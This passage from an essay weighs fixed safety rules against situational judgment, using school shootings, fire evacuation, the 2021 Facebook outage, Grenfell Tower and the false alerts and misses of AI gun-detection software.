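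Better locks could have removed part of this conflict. Teachers at the school had to lock their classroom doors with a key from the hallway, which meant stepping out toward the gunman. A lock that teachers can set from inside, with an inside handle that always opens the door, keeps an attacker out and still lets the class leave if there is smoke, although someone still has to decide whether the class should leave.

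One possible remedy is to delay the alarm. The American fire alarm code lets some buildings give trained staff 15 seconds to acknowledge a signal from a detector and up to three minutes to investigate before the general alarm sounds. A signal from a second detector cancels the delay, which is important in a real fire. But dust from gunfire might well set off two detectors, so the delay might not have helped at Parkland.

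Delaying every evacuation would also be dangerous. In 1958 a fire at Our Lady of the Angels School in Chicago killed 95 pupils and teachers. American schools have had many fires since, but none nearly as deadly, and in recent decades shootings have killed far more students than fires have. Fires kill so few students partly because schools have detectors, hold drills and evacuate promptly, so the low death toll doesn't mean schools should worry less about fire.

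Attackers can also exploit a rule that everybody knows. In 1998, two boys attacked Westside Middle School in Arkansas. One set off the fire alarm to bring people outside, where both boys shot at them, killing four students and a teacher. If the rule were to stay indoors during a suspected attack, an attacker could exploit that by starting a fire.

### When Facebook's systems failed together

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. The New York Times reported that some Facebook employees could not get into company buildings because their badges had stopped working. Nobody was trapped, but some of the people locked out could presumably have helped with the repair.

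Santosh Janardhan, who ran Facebook's infrastructure, explained the cause on the company's engineering blog. During routine maintenance, a command accidentally disconnected all of Facebook's data centers from one another. A program that should have blocked the command had a bug. Facebook's smaller facilities could no longer reach the data centers, so, as designed, they withdrew the internet addresses of the servers that direct people to its websites. This default makes sense if one facility has a bad connection, since traffic can go to the others. But all of them withdrew the addresses at once, so nobody could find Facebook.

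Engineers then had to visit the data centers. Janardhan wrote that these were hard to enter, and that the equipment inside was hard to alter even for someone standing next to it. These protections against intruders slowed the repair. He thought the extra security was still worth a slower recovery from a rare failure, which is plausible for a company that holds private data on billions of people.

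The badges are harder to defend. If people have to go through a door to fix the network, the door should not need that network to open. A card reader can store a recent list of valid badges and use it when it cannot reach the central computer, but someone dismissed that morning might still get in. A company could avoid this risk at its most important doors by giving a few trusted employees mechanical keys instead.

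### Fixed rules and software that judges the situation

A fixed rule is best when there is very little time, when a wrong judgment could be fatal, and when the emergency may damage the equipment needed to make the judgment. A person at an exit door in a fire faces all three conditions. The rule that the handle always works also has little downside, because it doesn't make the building much easier to enter, so software could not improve on it much.

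Advice about whether to leave is different, because the right answer depends on what is happening, and a person or machine has to notice when the assumption behind the advice has failed. At Grenfell Tower in London, where 72 people died in a fire in 2017, the standard advice was to stay in one's apartment. That works if the fire remains in the apartment where it started, but this one spread up the outside of the building. The fire brigade kept to the advice for nearly two hours, and the public inquiry found that the brigade should have abandoned it much earlier.

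Omnilert sells software that looks for guns in security camera images, and the company advertises that an alert can automatically lock doors. In January 2025 the software missed the gun in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville because the cameras were not in the right place to show it. That December a Florida middle school went into lockdown after a competing system, ZeroEyes, flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes has people check its alerts before sending them out, but this did not prevent the mistake.

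Suppose 1,000 schools use such software, each has one false alert a year, and one of them is attacked every ten years. That makes 10,000 false alerts for each real attack. If an alert only locks the outer doors against people coming in, a false one causes a few minutes of inconvenience, and the software may be worth having even if it is usually wrong. If it also kept people from leaving, each false alert would create a new danger. Even the correct alert might do harm, since it could lock students in with the gunman.

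Software could perhaps do more good by choosing what to tell people. At Parkland, a system that detected gunshots on the first floor and no flames could have told everyone on the third floor to stay in their rooms. The system would need to be very reliable, because the same message in a real fire could repeat the mistake made at Grenfell. But if the classroom doors still opened from inside, students who smelled smoke could ignore the message and leave.
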